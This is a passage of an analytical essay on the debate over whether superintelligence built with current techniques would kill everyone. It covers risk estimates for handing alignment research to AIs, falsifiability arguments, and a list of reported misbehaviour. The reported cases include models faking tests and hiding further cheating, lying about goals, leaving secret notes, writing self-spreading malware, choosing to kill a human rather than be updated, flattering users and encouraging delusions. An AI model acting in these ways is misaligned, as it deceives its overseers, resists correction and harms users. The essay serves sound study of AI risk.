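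A commenter called Vaniver didn't see how it helped to point out that the future will be different, if current techniques seem lethal and future ones might be worse. Vaniver added that everyone, including Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that there will be no alignment problem once somebody has solved it. Greenblatt replied that the first stage only requires people to align one kind of system, just capable enough to replace human researchers, which he considers far easier than aligning something wildly superhuman. He doesn't count this as solving the alignment problem, just as he doesn't call it a solution when an existing chatbot is helpful and doesn't plot to take over.

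If this plan worked, the unqualified thesis would be false, since someone would have built superintelligence and people would have survived. The qualified thesis could still be true if "current techniques" means the techniques used on the superintelligence itself, because the AIs would have replaced today's techniques by then. It would be false if the phrase also covers whatever grows out of today's techniques when developers hand research to AIs. Greenblatt thinks Yudkowsky and Soares intend this second reading. He tested it with an extreme case, asking whether the understanding of alignment would still be anything like today's after a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years working on it. He suspected that the real crux was whether people could safely get that work out of the AIs at all.

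Raemon's post gives several reasons to doubt the plan of using AI to do alignment research. People struggle to tell which human alignment research is useful, so they have no good data for training an AI to do it. Research that lasts months or years requires an AI that keeps setting itself new goals and finding ways around obstacles, and such an AI would achieve more if it didn't have to obey. Security is hard, especially with thousands of models running at once. Alignment research may also be one of the most dangerous tasks to give an AI, because the AI has to think about how to build a smarter version of itself, and the skills for aligning an AI with humans also help it manipulate them. Nina Panickssery, another commenter, rejected the argument about goals, saying that an AI can be very good at pursuing many goals without relentlessly pursuing one of its own.

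These are arguments for the second bridging premise. They identify something that would have to go wrong even if superintelligence were decades away.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that people could get so much alignment work out of AIs without pausing or slowing down first. Greenblatt disagreed, but admitted he had never properly analysed whether alignment could keep up, and said he expected to end up thinking the risk was higher. He then wrote a rough estimate under *The title is reasonable*.

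He assumed that an AI company spends 5 per cent of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, on top of any safety work that pays for itself, and never slows down by more than that. The estimate depends on whether people could align "Deferable AI", meaning AI capable enough for people to hand it all the safety work, and whether that AI could then keep its successors aligned while the other 95 per cent of resources went into making AI more capable.

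For the first question, he supposed that Deferable AI arrives in late 2030, five years after he wrote. He assumed that AI barely speeds up safety research for the first three years, then multiplies progress by about 2.5 in the fourth year and 4 in the fifth. Researchers would therefore get about nine and a half years' worth of work (3 + 2.5 + 4). He then considered two ways to fail.

| Ways to fail with Deferable AI | Safety effort spent as he expects | Safety effort spent ideally |
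|---|---|---|
| The AI is scheming, that is, hiding goals of its own | 25% | 15% |
| The AI isn't scheming, but people still fail to hand the work over safely | 60% | 20% |
| His overall risk at this stage | About 70% | About 25% |

The 70 per cent follows if the second failure can happen only when the AI isn't scheming. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.75 × 0.40, or 30 per cent. The same calculation with ideal spending gives a risk of 32 per cent, a little above his figure of 25. He later added a correction saying the 60 per cent was too pessimistic, but that he didn't know what he thought overall. Lowering the 60 per cent to 40, for example, would reduce the risk with expected spending from 70 to 55 per cent. The 60 per cent also includes cases where companies never try to hand over the work, and their other plans might succeed.

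Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged Greenblatt's pessimism about the second failure. He argued that by this stage, work on making AI more capable will also depend on good judgement in tasks that are hard to check. He asked why alignment research should go wrong when capabilities research doesn't, if the AIs aren't scheming. Greenblatt answered that capabilities researchers get better feedback on whether their work has succeeded. Shah accepted that this is true now, mainly because alignment researchers are waiting for the systems they most need to study, but he expected the difference to shrink by the time Deferable AI exists.

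For the second question, Greenblatt supposed that humanity survives if more than 100,000 AIs working in parallel do the equivalent of 20 consecutive years of safety research before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable than Deferable AI. On a bell curve, that is the gap between the average and about the top one in 740. He guessed that Deferable AI would work at 40 times human speed, so the research would take half a year. He thought it about 65 per cent likely that AI would cross the gap in less than half a year.

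This is less worrying because the safety researchers would be improving too. Greenblatt guessed that AIs one standard deviation better than Deferable AI would work about three times as fast, and AIs two standard deviations better about ten times as fast. If their speed kept rising smoothly at that rate, it would average about nine times the starting speed, and they would finish the 20 years of work in about three weeks. Greenblatt's own figure is 0.05 years, or 18 days. He thought AI would probably take longer than that to cross the gap, and gave this stage an 80 per cent chance of going well.

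The 70 and 25 per cent figures cover only the first stage. Greenblatt didn't combine the stages, but multiplying his numbers gives a total risk of about 76 per cent with expected spending and 40 per cent with ideal spending. He left out some things that could lower the total, such as AIs persuading a company's leaders to change course. These are still alarming numbers from someone who thinks the book overclaims. He differs most clearly from the book in estimating that spending the same 5 per cent of resources better would cut the first-stage risk by almost two-thirds. If the second bridging premise were true, better spending would make hardly any difference.

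Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, noticed that Greenblatt's estimate ignored a correlation, and Greenblatt agreed. If research turns out to need more effort than expected, AI will improve more slowly, which leaves more time, but alignment will probably also need more effort. The two effects partly cancel out, so there would be fewer very easy and very hard cases. Lifland thought that accounting for this would make an optimist more optimistic and a pessimist more pessimistic.

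Habryka objected that the amount of labour had changed. Greenblatt's extreme case had a million AIs working for 100 years each, or 100 million years of work. Greenblatt's estimate had 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, or two million years of work, which is 50 times less. This affects the schedule, because at 40 times human speed, 100 consecutive years of work would take two and a half years, while 20 would take six months. Habryka still disagreed with the smaller figure, but no longer ruled it out.

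Greenblatt replied that the larger figure was an example of something that clearly wouldn't count as current techniques and understanding, while the smaller was perhaps his best guess at how much labour would remove most of the risk. He called his modelling crude and said that even this difference was within his margin of error.

This explains the numbers but weakens his argument about the book. The larger figure shows that enough AI labour would take people outside the qualified thesis, but not that a fiftieth of that labour would. Someone defending the book could concede the extreme case and still say the path in Greenblatt's estimate counts as something like current techniques.

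### Soares's reply

Soares answered the critics in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, giving one reason about people and another about the first critical try. Plans for AI-assisted alignment reminded him of the old assumption, which Sabien also mentioned, that developers would keep a dangerous AI off the internet. Instead, companies trained their AIs on connected servers and, according to Soares, evaluated them only after training. Another commenter corrected him, saying that some companies do run safety tests during training. Soares thought the real failure was that humanity came nowhere near the competence such plans assume.

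His other reason was that, while mistakes are still survivable, people will predictably learn too little to get through the moment when a mistake is final. He called these reasons his main cruxes.

Soares also complained that many critics seemed to want the book to address their "unpublished plan for pitting AIs against AIs", when they could have joined its call for the world to stop. Shlegeris said this wasn't what he meant at all, and pointed to Greenblatt's argument about labour from weaker AIs. Soares referred him to the book's online resources and summarized their answer. He doubted that anyone could combine lots of "dumb labor" into a solution, that finding problems would let people fix them, or that humans could tell when research was on the right track. He called all this "one branch of a larger disjunctive argument". The other branches were his reasons about human competence and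 the first critical try, which he thought also applied strongly.

Soares acknowledged that the book might not go as deep as critics wanted, but he didn't see enough hope in these plans to say more about them to a general audience. So he largely accepts Shlegeris's observation that the book contains little about the second bridging premise, but he disagrees that it should have contained more.

Shlegeris thought that a lot will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence, and that the changes don't obviously make humanity safe but do substantially reduce the risk. Soares asked whether he had something more concrete in mind, such as weak AIs helping people discover a new and more comprehensible kind of AI. Soares granted that if there was one such story there might be many, which would support the claim that the future has a much better chance than if "ChatGPT-6 was all it took".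 Greenblatt preferred his own version, in which methods close to today's are good enough for the first handover. He added that "doable" didn't mean easy, or likely to happen by default.

The story Soares suggested doesn't challenge the book's qualified thesis, because the AIs that people finally build are not the kind the thesis describes. Greenblatt's story poses more of a challenge, because something like current techniques has to succeed on AIs that are already slightly superhuman.

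Greenblatt and Soares also disagreed about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt argued that a patient AI would need to give up only about a billionth of its resources, or much less, to keep humans alive. He expected a takeover to kill most people, but thought there was only about a 30 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. Soares replied that however few resources this took, an AI would need a reason to give them up, and that nobody knows how to give it one. He also counted more outcomes as "death", including one in which the AI replaces humans with creatures that are to us as dogs are to wolves. Greenblatt agreed to count the horrifying cases as death, but he thought people might well survive in the normal sense. Neither regarded that as a good outcome, since the AI would still control the future.

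### When a disjunctive argument is sound

A disjunctive argument, which offers several reasons that would each be enough to establish the conclusion, can be very strong. Suppose a plan can fail in three independent ways, each with a 50 per cent chance. The chance that it avoids all three and succeeds is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A critic who rules out one of them raises the chance of success to only 25 per cent. Soares can therefore fairly say that answering his doubts about AI labour would not rescue the plan.

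But while all three of his reasons support the conclusion that the plan will fail in practice, not all of them support the qualified thesis. Companies too careless to do alignment research properly will probably build superintelligence badly, but their carelessness isn't evidence about whether a careful handover would work. Raemon used the same reasoning in the book's favour to set aside hopes for a careful company, and anyone who accepts that reasoning can't then count carelessness as support for the thesis.

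The reasons also support different claims. The first is about human behaviour and supports the timeline claim. The doubts about AI labour support a method-bound claim, that alignment will fail with a set of methods that includes research done by AIs. The argument from the first critical try could support either claim, depending on what people manage to learn beforehand. A pessimist who switched between the two claims without saying so would be drifting.

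If AIs slightly above human level turned out to be trustworthy and good at judging research, all three of Soares's reasons would weaken together. People would need less skill to use such AIs, the AIs' work would be worth more, and humanity would reach the first critical try better prepared. Multiplying the three chances of success as if they were independent would then make failure look more certain than it is.

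Giving up a reason should also lower the speaker's confidence. In the example, ruling out one way to fail reduces the chance of failure from 87.5 to 75 per cent. If someone gives up one reason, moves to the next and stays just as confident, they either weren't relying on the first or have changed the claim to protect the conclusion.

Soares does well on this test. He set out his reasons while he still held all of them, said which mattered most to him, and called the argument disjunctive, so his reply isn't drift. But his reply supports a forecast about humanity more than it supports the book's sentence about techniques. A reader who wants to know whether that sentence is true should set the first reason aside.

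### "One critical try" and "nothing can be learned beforehand"

Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of a related shift three years earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He said that Yudkowsky often equivocates between two claims, that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because he expected that people could learn a lot. He agreed that solving a scientific problem without learning from failure would be incredibly hard. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers usually choose problems they can make progress on, whereas nobody has ensured that alignment is soluble.

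One reader, whose private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* had much in common with Christiano's, also wrote that Yudkowsky "badly equivocates" between two claims. The first is that alignment is hard, or that a particular approach doesn't obviously solve it. The second is that people can't possibly solve it in the time available. Shlegeris made a similar charge against the book.

*AGI Ruin* only partly supports Christiano's complaint, because Yudkowsky grants in it that developers can learn from weak systems. He and Christiano therefore disagree about how much of the problem will be visible in advance.

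*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived the dispute. It says that humanity gets only one shot at the real test, and Collier argued that this rests on the unstated premise that today's AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that present work is relevant but insufficient. It compares the situation to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers already know about spacecraft would still be useful. Similarly, work on weaker AIs gives people practice on related and probably easier problems, but not a second try at the real one. The essay also mentions that an AI too weak to take over the world has little reason to think about doing so, so the first dangerous AI might be the first to scheme seriously, though it calls this question hard to judge.

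The asteroid comparison separates the two claims, but having only one attempt doesn't mean that the attempt will fail. To conclude that it will, a pessimist has to show that the preparation will fall short, so the argument again needs Shlegeris's second bridging premise. In a footnote to *The title is reasonable*, Raemon calls the complaint about equivocation valid against Yudkowsky but not against the book's thesis. Raemon says that if people survive because they learned useful things first, their understanding is no longer anywhere near today's. This protects the thesis, but only by leaving open whether people will learn enough.

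How much they can learn also depends on how long the most informative AIs remain the most advanced ones. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says the difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than a human. Any plan to use such systems to help defend against later ones requires an interval before much more competent systems arrive. Greenblatt's estimate would still hold if that interval were a few weeks, but only if his guesses about the speed of AI researchers are roughly right.

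### MacAskill on "insufficient"

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, asked what justifies the word "insufficient" in a reply to MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who had criticized his short review of the book. If the claim is that present work falls short, MacAskill wrote, how can anyone be so confident when later work may have help from AIs with roughly human abilities, and extra time gained by controlling those AIs or making deals with them? He still didn't see the case that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

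MacAskill has put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and he thinks his general strategy of pursuing many technical and political measures at once is compatible with any risk from 1 to 40 per cent. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of much faster progress. He therefore rejects the second bridging premise even though he expects much of the speed that would make it plausible.

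Another participant reversed his question and asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. Like Sabien's remark about the burden of proof, this question may be enough to support a moratorium, but not a forecast of near-certain extinction. MacAskill agreed that a person could consistently put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and believe that only a moratorium would reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who held that view.

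MacAskill had asked a language model to summarize the book, to keep his own biases out of the summary. The summary included the claim that building a superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal for humanity" but left out the condition about techniques. MacAskill was therefore criticizing the unqualified thesis, and a defender could say that he had missed the book's actual claim. However, the model worked from the book's text, so the omission is evidence for Shlegeris's complaint that the text doesn't keep the condition in view. The evidence is slight because language models often drop qualifications when they summarize.

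Shlegeris told Bensinger that the book chose to centre a claim he and MacAskill reject, although much weaker claims matter most for decisions. Bensinger had listed some of these weaker claims, including that AI companies are wildly irresponsible, that governments should get very involved, and that the world might at some point want a slowdown or a halt. He said that agreement on such points was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or worse. None of these claims needs a bridging premise. But an immediate worldwide halt lasting decades is harder to justify without the second bridging premise, because if preparation could be enough, a shorter delay or better-directed research might remove much of the same risk.

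## Whether the pessimistic claims can be refuted

Barnett and colleagues argued in November 2025 that hardly anything people could observe today would change Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that superintelligence will kill everyone. The critics ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, and accept that asking for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems", the critics consider it "functionally unfalsifiable".

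Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat new evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about alignment long before language models became prominent. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two didn't foresee these models or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet they maintain that their theories were always compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues don't say whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be proven wrong, because they think the result is the same.

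Vagueness and reinterpretation are slightly different problems for someone deciding what to believe. Vagueness is a fault in the theory itself, and its proponents can fix it by saying more exactly what they expect. That won't prevent reinterpretation, which is a fault in how people defend a theory, however precise it is.

### The 2024 exchange about predictions

Barnett had made the charge in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's announcement of its communications strategy. He understood that several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent if there was no global pause; his own estimate was below 20. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything new about the years before the catastrophe. He argued that if they understood AI well enough to be so confident about the end, they should be able to predict earlier events that others could check.

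Barnett reported that Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict. Others in the discussion gave examples where the endpoint is easier. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction without being able to observe the intermediate states. Someone who can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish can still be sure of losing to it.

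Barnett replied that chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that AI development ends in one particular state whatever route it takes, let alone one in which everyone is dead. He thought the chess comparison was too vague to assess. It puts all humans on one side and all AIs on the other, and assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss and that the AI wants to win. It also leaves open whether winning means getting more resources or killing everyone.

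Another participant suggested a more moderate standard. People who know how something will end can't predict everything that happens before then, but they can usually predict something specific to their theory. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month, though perhaps not what colour it is. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. By this standard, pessimists should be able to predict something distinctive about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, but not necessarily the things critics ask them to predict.

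Barnett agreed that superintelligence was possible and might be dangerous, but he disputed a probability above 80 per cent. Someone objected that people guessed centuries ago that humans would fly, because birds could, without knowing what an aircraft would look like. They did, but birds showed only that flight was possible, and a probability that high needs more support than evidence of possibility.

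In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go in many other ways. *Resources for Introduction* has the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and in their view the ending is the easy call. Declining to predict one detailed story is sensible, but they should still make some predictions about the years before the end.

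A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes it harder to separate the outcome from the events leading to it. According to the review, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If the outcome is easy to predict whatever happens before it, then decades of research and help from weaker AIs won't change it. This is the bridging premise that Shlegeris found in the book, that a very different world would produce the same outcome. A pessimist therefore can't support that premise by arguing that the outcome is predictable, because the two claims are the same.

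### Whether optimists have the same problem

Some defenders of the pessimists argue that a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory, and that the two can be tested against each other only where their predictions differ. One defender used a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who warn the dog predict that the room will get hotter and brighter, and they would be wrong if the fire went out. But these predictions can't settle an argument with someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will survive anyway. Similarly, the defender said, pessimists have made risky predictions compared with people who thought AGI was far away or would be a mere tool. But neither the pessimists nor the optimists who also expect powerful AI agents have so far made predictions that distinguish their views from each other.

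Another participant objected that this isn't what the word normally means. People may be able to refute a statement but not its opposite. For example, if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the statement that he won't return, but if he didn't return tomorrow, that would refute neither that statement nor the statement that he will.

The ordinary meaning is right for judging a single claim, but the comparison matters when choosing between forecasts. If Barnett and MIRI expect the same observations until superintelligence arrives, the lack of a test is no reason to prefer Barnett's forecast. He puts the chance of survival at more than 80 per cent, so he is roughly as confident as the people he criticizes. He relies mainly on past technologies having turned out well, but whether AI resembles them is part of the dispute.

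The defender also complained that critics had changed their position. Nearly everyone, the defender said, once claimed that AGI wasn't coming and wouldn't kill people if it did. Later they accepted that it was coming but dismissed the rest of MIRI's claim as unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves some credit for taking AI seriously early, but critics answered that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had also done so, and that being right about the importance of AI doesn't show that someone is right about alignment.

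One participant reread MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found predictions that an AI can, for example, earn money, be charismatic and prove a famous mathematical conjecture. These have held up well, but the word "can" makes them very hard to refute. Even if the chatbots of 2025 had had no charm at all, the prediction about charisma could still have come true later.

A separate discussion distinguished claims that are untestable in principle from those that are untestable in practice. If no conceivable observation could contradict a claim, it has no factual content, but a claim that nobody can safely check yet may still be meaningful and true. "Any superintelligence built with these methods will kill everyone" is untestable only in practice, since running one would test it. Part of the difficulty is that pessimists expect some failures to appear only at that level of capability. One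 participant suggested being suspicious when someone is highly confident in a claim that people can't check in practice. This is a better criticism than "unfalsifiable", because it doesn't apply to people who merely warn that they can't rule out a disaster.

People can also criticize the arguments for a claim that they can't test until a superintelligence exists. Barnett and colleagues do this by attacking the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They conclude that developers have much finer control over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to their essay that developers adjust all those parameters with a simple measure of success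 and a simple update rule, which would easily fit into DNA. Access to every parameter doesn't give developers fine control if nobody knows which settings produce which motives.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that AIs have strange drives that mostly happen to coincide with helpfulness. An AI like this and an AI that really wants to help would behave the same way in ordinary conditions, so people have to look at unusual ones. They list six cases:

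- An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write malware that spreads by itself. Anthropic said it believed that the final version behaved roughly in line with other models already in use.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented as a test, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a human rather than undergo an update.
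- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, often faked tests on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Language models encouraged delusions, psychosis and suicide in some of their users.

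Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts, not what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice.

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human. They point out that Hitler was a real person and was wildly antisemitic, and that such behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them.

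S.K., a reader who published a point-by-point reply to the essay, thinks Grok's behaviour was alien because of what triggered it. xAI had allegedly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no human would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. The book's website gives other odd examples, including models that talk to each other until they produce gibberish, and one that kept walling up *Minecraft* players in a small box to protect them.

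These examples are stranger than the original six, but nobody in the exchange had said beforehand what would count as alien, so a defender can attribute almost any odd behaviour to an alien drive. The rival theory of human drives is just as flexible, because humans have lied, cheated, flattered and killed for all sorts of reasons. The six cases are good evidence against the view that companies can easily make AIs behave well in all conditions, but they don't help much in deciding whether the drives are alien or human.

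The case about psychosis also supports the narrower claim that a model can describe good behaviour correctly without behaving that way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if someone asks a language model whether it should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, it answers that this is harmful. In long conversations some models do it anyway. This doesn't show that the models are alien, since people also do things they know to be wrong.

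In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. S.K. made a similar point, comparing the alignment of human-like AIs to preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. Another commenter agreed that this danger was worth discussing but said it was a different argument, and that anyone who switched to it should acknowledge having dropped Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That commenter is right, because the danger from human-like motives may be serious but doesn't support the claim that AI motives will be alien.

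Even clear evidence that AIs have alien motives would not by itself show that "everyone dies", because such AIs might still refuse to seize power. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about this possibility than Yudkowsky and Soares, though he calls relying on it "extremely dangerous".

One reader of the Mechanize essay thought the book's two writers would have believed the same thing if none of the six cases had happened. This is a guess, but their website gives it some support. The site calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warns that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence. If that is a reason to discount the models' good behaviour, it applies to the six cases too.

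Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. Companies repeatedly train their models to seem friendly, so we would expect friendly behaviour whatever is going on inside. Misbehaviour that persists despite this training is stronger evidence, just as rudeness in a job interview is more informative than politeness. But if misbehaviour counts as evidence against a model, its absence must count at least slightly in the model's favour.

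### What a refutation would look like

The philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, why some statements can be refuted but not proved, and others proved but not refuted. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. By contrast, finding a white raven proves "there are white ravens", but finding only black ones never refutes it, because a white one may exist elsewhere.

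By Popper's logic, a single observation could refute the structural claim that no method can align a superintelligence, but no experiment could refute the optimist's claim that some method can. After a hundred methods had failed, someone could still hope that the next would work, and only a proof that alignment is impossible would end that hope. Aschenbrenner therefore took little risk of being refuted when he called alignment solvable, and would have taken more if he had named the method.

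| Statement | What would refute it | When people could find out |
|---|---|---|
| No method works (structural claim) | One method that works | By experiment, only after someone runs a superintelligence; by proof, at any time |
| Some method works | A proof that none can | At any time, if such a proof exists; never by experiment |
| No method in class C works (method-bound claim) | A method in C that works, with C fixed in advance | As for the structural claim; its supporting theory may be testable on weaker systems |
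| A working method will probably come too late (timeline claim) | Strictly nothing, because of "probably"; a working method in time counts heavily against it | Dates can pass at any time; whether a method works may be clear only at the end |

Even running a superintelligence might not settle the structural claim. If it kills nobody in its first week, it may be aligned or may just be waiting to act. The theory that Ellen and Landry defend, that self-sustaining machines will eventually make the Earth unlivable, is especially hard to refute because it allows disaster to take a thousand years, so a century of peaceful coexistence wouldn't contradict it. A claim that humans will be gone within 100 years of the first self-sufficient AI would be much easier to test.

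*AGI Ruin* sets a low bar for success, which is that an AI completes one enormous engineering task and most people probably survive. This makes Yudkowsky's claim easier to test than the claim that alignment is impossible. People would know the result soon after the task was finished, although one success wouldn't show what the odds had been, and a failure might leave nobody alive to confirm that he was right.

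A method-bound claim can be refuted only if people specify which methods it covers before they know the result. Raemon reads "current techniques" as training so opaque that developers can't predict what it will produce. If someone used gradient descent to build a superintelligence and everybody survived, a defender could say that its makers must have understood it unusually well, so the book's thesis never covered it. If survival itself counted as proof of understanding, nothing could refute the thesis. Raemon partly avoids this by saying that a few more years of interpretability research at the current pace would fairly clearly not be enough. So if somebody builds a superintelligence after those few years of ordinary progress and humanity is fine, the thesis is false.

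The claim that methods in C will fail with superintelligence implies nothing by itself about today's chatbots, but the reason for believing it may. Yudkowsky and Soares think training selects for good behaviour without determining the motives behind it. They should therefore expect models that behave well in ordinary use to behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, and they do say to look there. So Barnett and colleagues go too far if they mean that the theory implies nothing about earlier systems, though their complaint is fairer if they mean that the prediction is too vague. A more precise prediction would specify the models, the conditions, how often bad behaviour should occur, and whether it should become rarer as companies train against it.

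Other evidence might come from inside the network. Under the question *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a language model can switch between personas, and that the machinery that chooses among them is what matters. Testing one persona's behaviour can't show which drives are at work in that machinery, but a method for reading the network might. This part of the theory is therefore testable in principle, though nobody has a way to test it yet.

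A timeline claim becomes testable when someone gives it a date and a probability. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky recalls declaring in the early 2020s that he did not expect technical work on alignment to "complete in time". This is a timeline claim without a date, because "in time" means before superintelligence, whenever that comes. It therefore can't be refuted by the passing of any particular year.

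Suppose a pessimist had given a 90 per cent chance that someone would build a superintelligence by the end of 2035 without a working method for aligning it. If nobody had by then, that would count against the forecast without refuting it, because forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence should fail one time in ten. Shorter-range forecasts would be a better test, and the results would come years before any superintelligence. Someone who makes twenty predictions with 90 per cent confidence should get about eighteen right. If the predictions are independent and the confidence is justified, the chance of getting ten or fewer right is about seven in a million. Such a result would show that the forecaster was overconfident, but it would bear on their superintelligence forecast only if the shorter-range predictions came from the same theory.

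### Honest revision and evasion

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's methods closer to theology than to science because the two reason at length about hypothetical, immensely powerful beings and explain themselves in parables. This criticism goes beyond saying that the two are wrong, since belief in a flat Earth, Barnett and colleagues say, is also wrong but starts from observations.

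The philosopher Antony Flew described how such reasoning can go wrong in *Theology and Falsification* (1950). In his story, adapted from another philosopher, two explorers find a clearing in the jungle with flowers and weeds. One believes that a gardener looks after it, and the other is sceptical. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. When the fence catches no one and the dogs never bark, he says the gardener also can't be touched and has no scent. The sceptic finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one. Flew called this process "death by a thousand qualifications", because each qualification protects the belief but removes some of its content, until none is left.

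Barnett and colleagues raise a similar objection to claims about hidden motives. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. Millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch them planning to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over the world or survive without humans, so none would gain anything by trying.

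This reply is reasonable. The cookie comparison is incomplete, because nobody has trained the coworker by repeatedly adjusting their brain until they seemed generous. Yudkowsky and Soares have an independent reason to distrust friendly behaviour, since companies reward it, while the believer in Flew's story has no independent reason to think that gardeners are invisible. But if friendly behaviour is a product of training, weak AIs have no reason to rebel, and lessons from today's models may not apply to superintelligence, then very little that happens in the next few years could count against the theory.

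S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there was a decent chance that companies would eventually get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Yudkowsky said this in advance, so it isn't an excuse made after the fact. But if continued psychosis supports the theory, and its disappearance would only mean that the weirdness was better hidden, then this case can't test the theory. S.K. also reports tests in which Kimi K2, a model whose makers didn't train it to flatter users, encouraged psychosis least. That suggests a more ordinary cause, namely that some companies had rewarded their models for pleasing people.

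The words "with anything like current techniques" also qualify the thesis, but it still rules out people building a superintelligence with today's methods and understanding and surviving. Stating a narrower claim isn't evasion if the speaker also stops drawing the wider conclusion. Flew's objection would apply if people broadened or narrowed the meaning of "like" after each result.

Flew's story shows how a claim can become empty, but every successful science changes its claims, and the story doesn't show which changes are legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, scientists protect a theory's central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around them. An adjustment is progressive if it also predicts something new, and better still if the prediction turns out to be true. A theory degenerates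 when its defenders' adjustments only explain known facts.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but nobody confirmed that it existed. Proposing Vulcan was still honest, because people could look for it and find that it wasn't there.

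Critics in the 2024 discussion pointed to a possible case of pessimists revising their claims. They said that MIRI had once illustrated the danger with machines that carry out a wish literally, with disastrous results, and that it was a surprise when language models mostly did what people meant. Yudkowsky and Soares now emphasize that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. Whether or not this is a change of view, it could pass Lakatos's test. If understanding and caring are separate, models should keep doing things that they themselves describe as wrong, including in situations their makers haven't yet patched. The cases of psychosis fit this prediction, but the website presents them after the fact. They would have been stronger evidence if someone had published the prediction first.

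A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that, before MIRI existed, machine-learning researchers already knew that AIs would cheat on their tasks, which people sometimes credit MIRI with predicting. In a paper from 1998, a program rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target learned to ride in circles. In another, from 2004, a Lego robot learned to collect rewards by driving back and forth along one stretch of track. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating fits the pessimists' theory, but it doesn't confirm a prediction that was new to the field, and the pessimists' opponents can explain it too.

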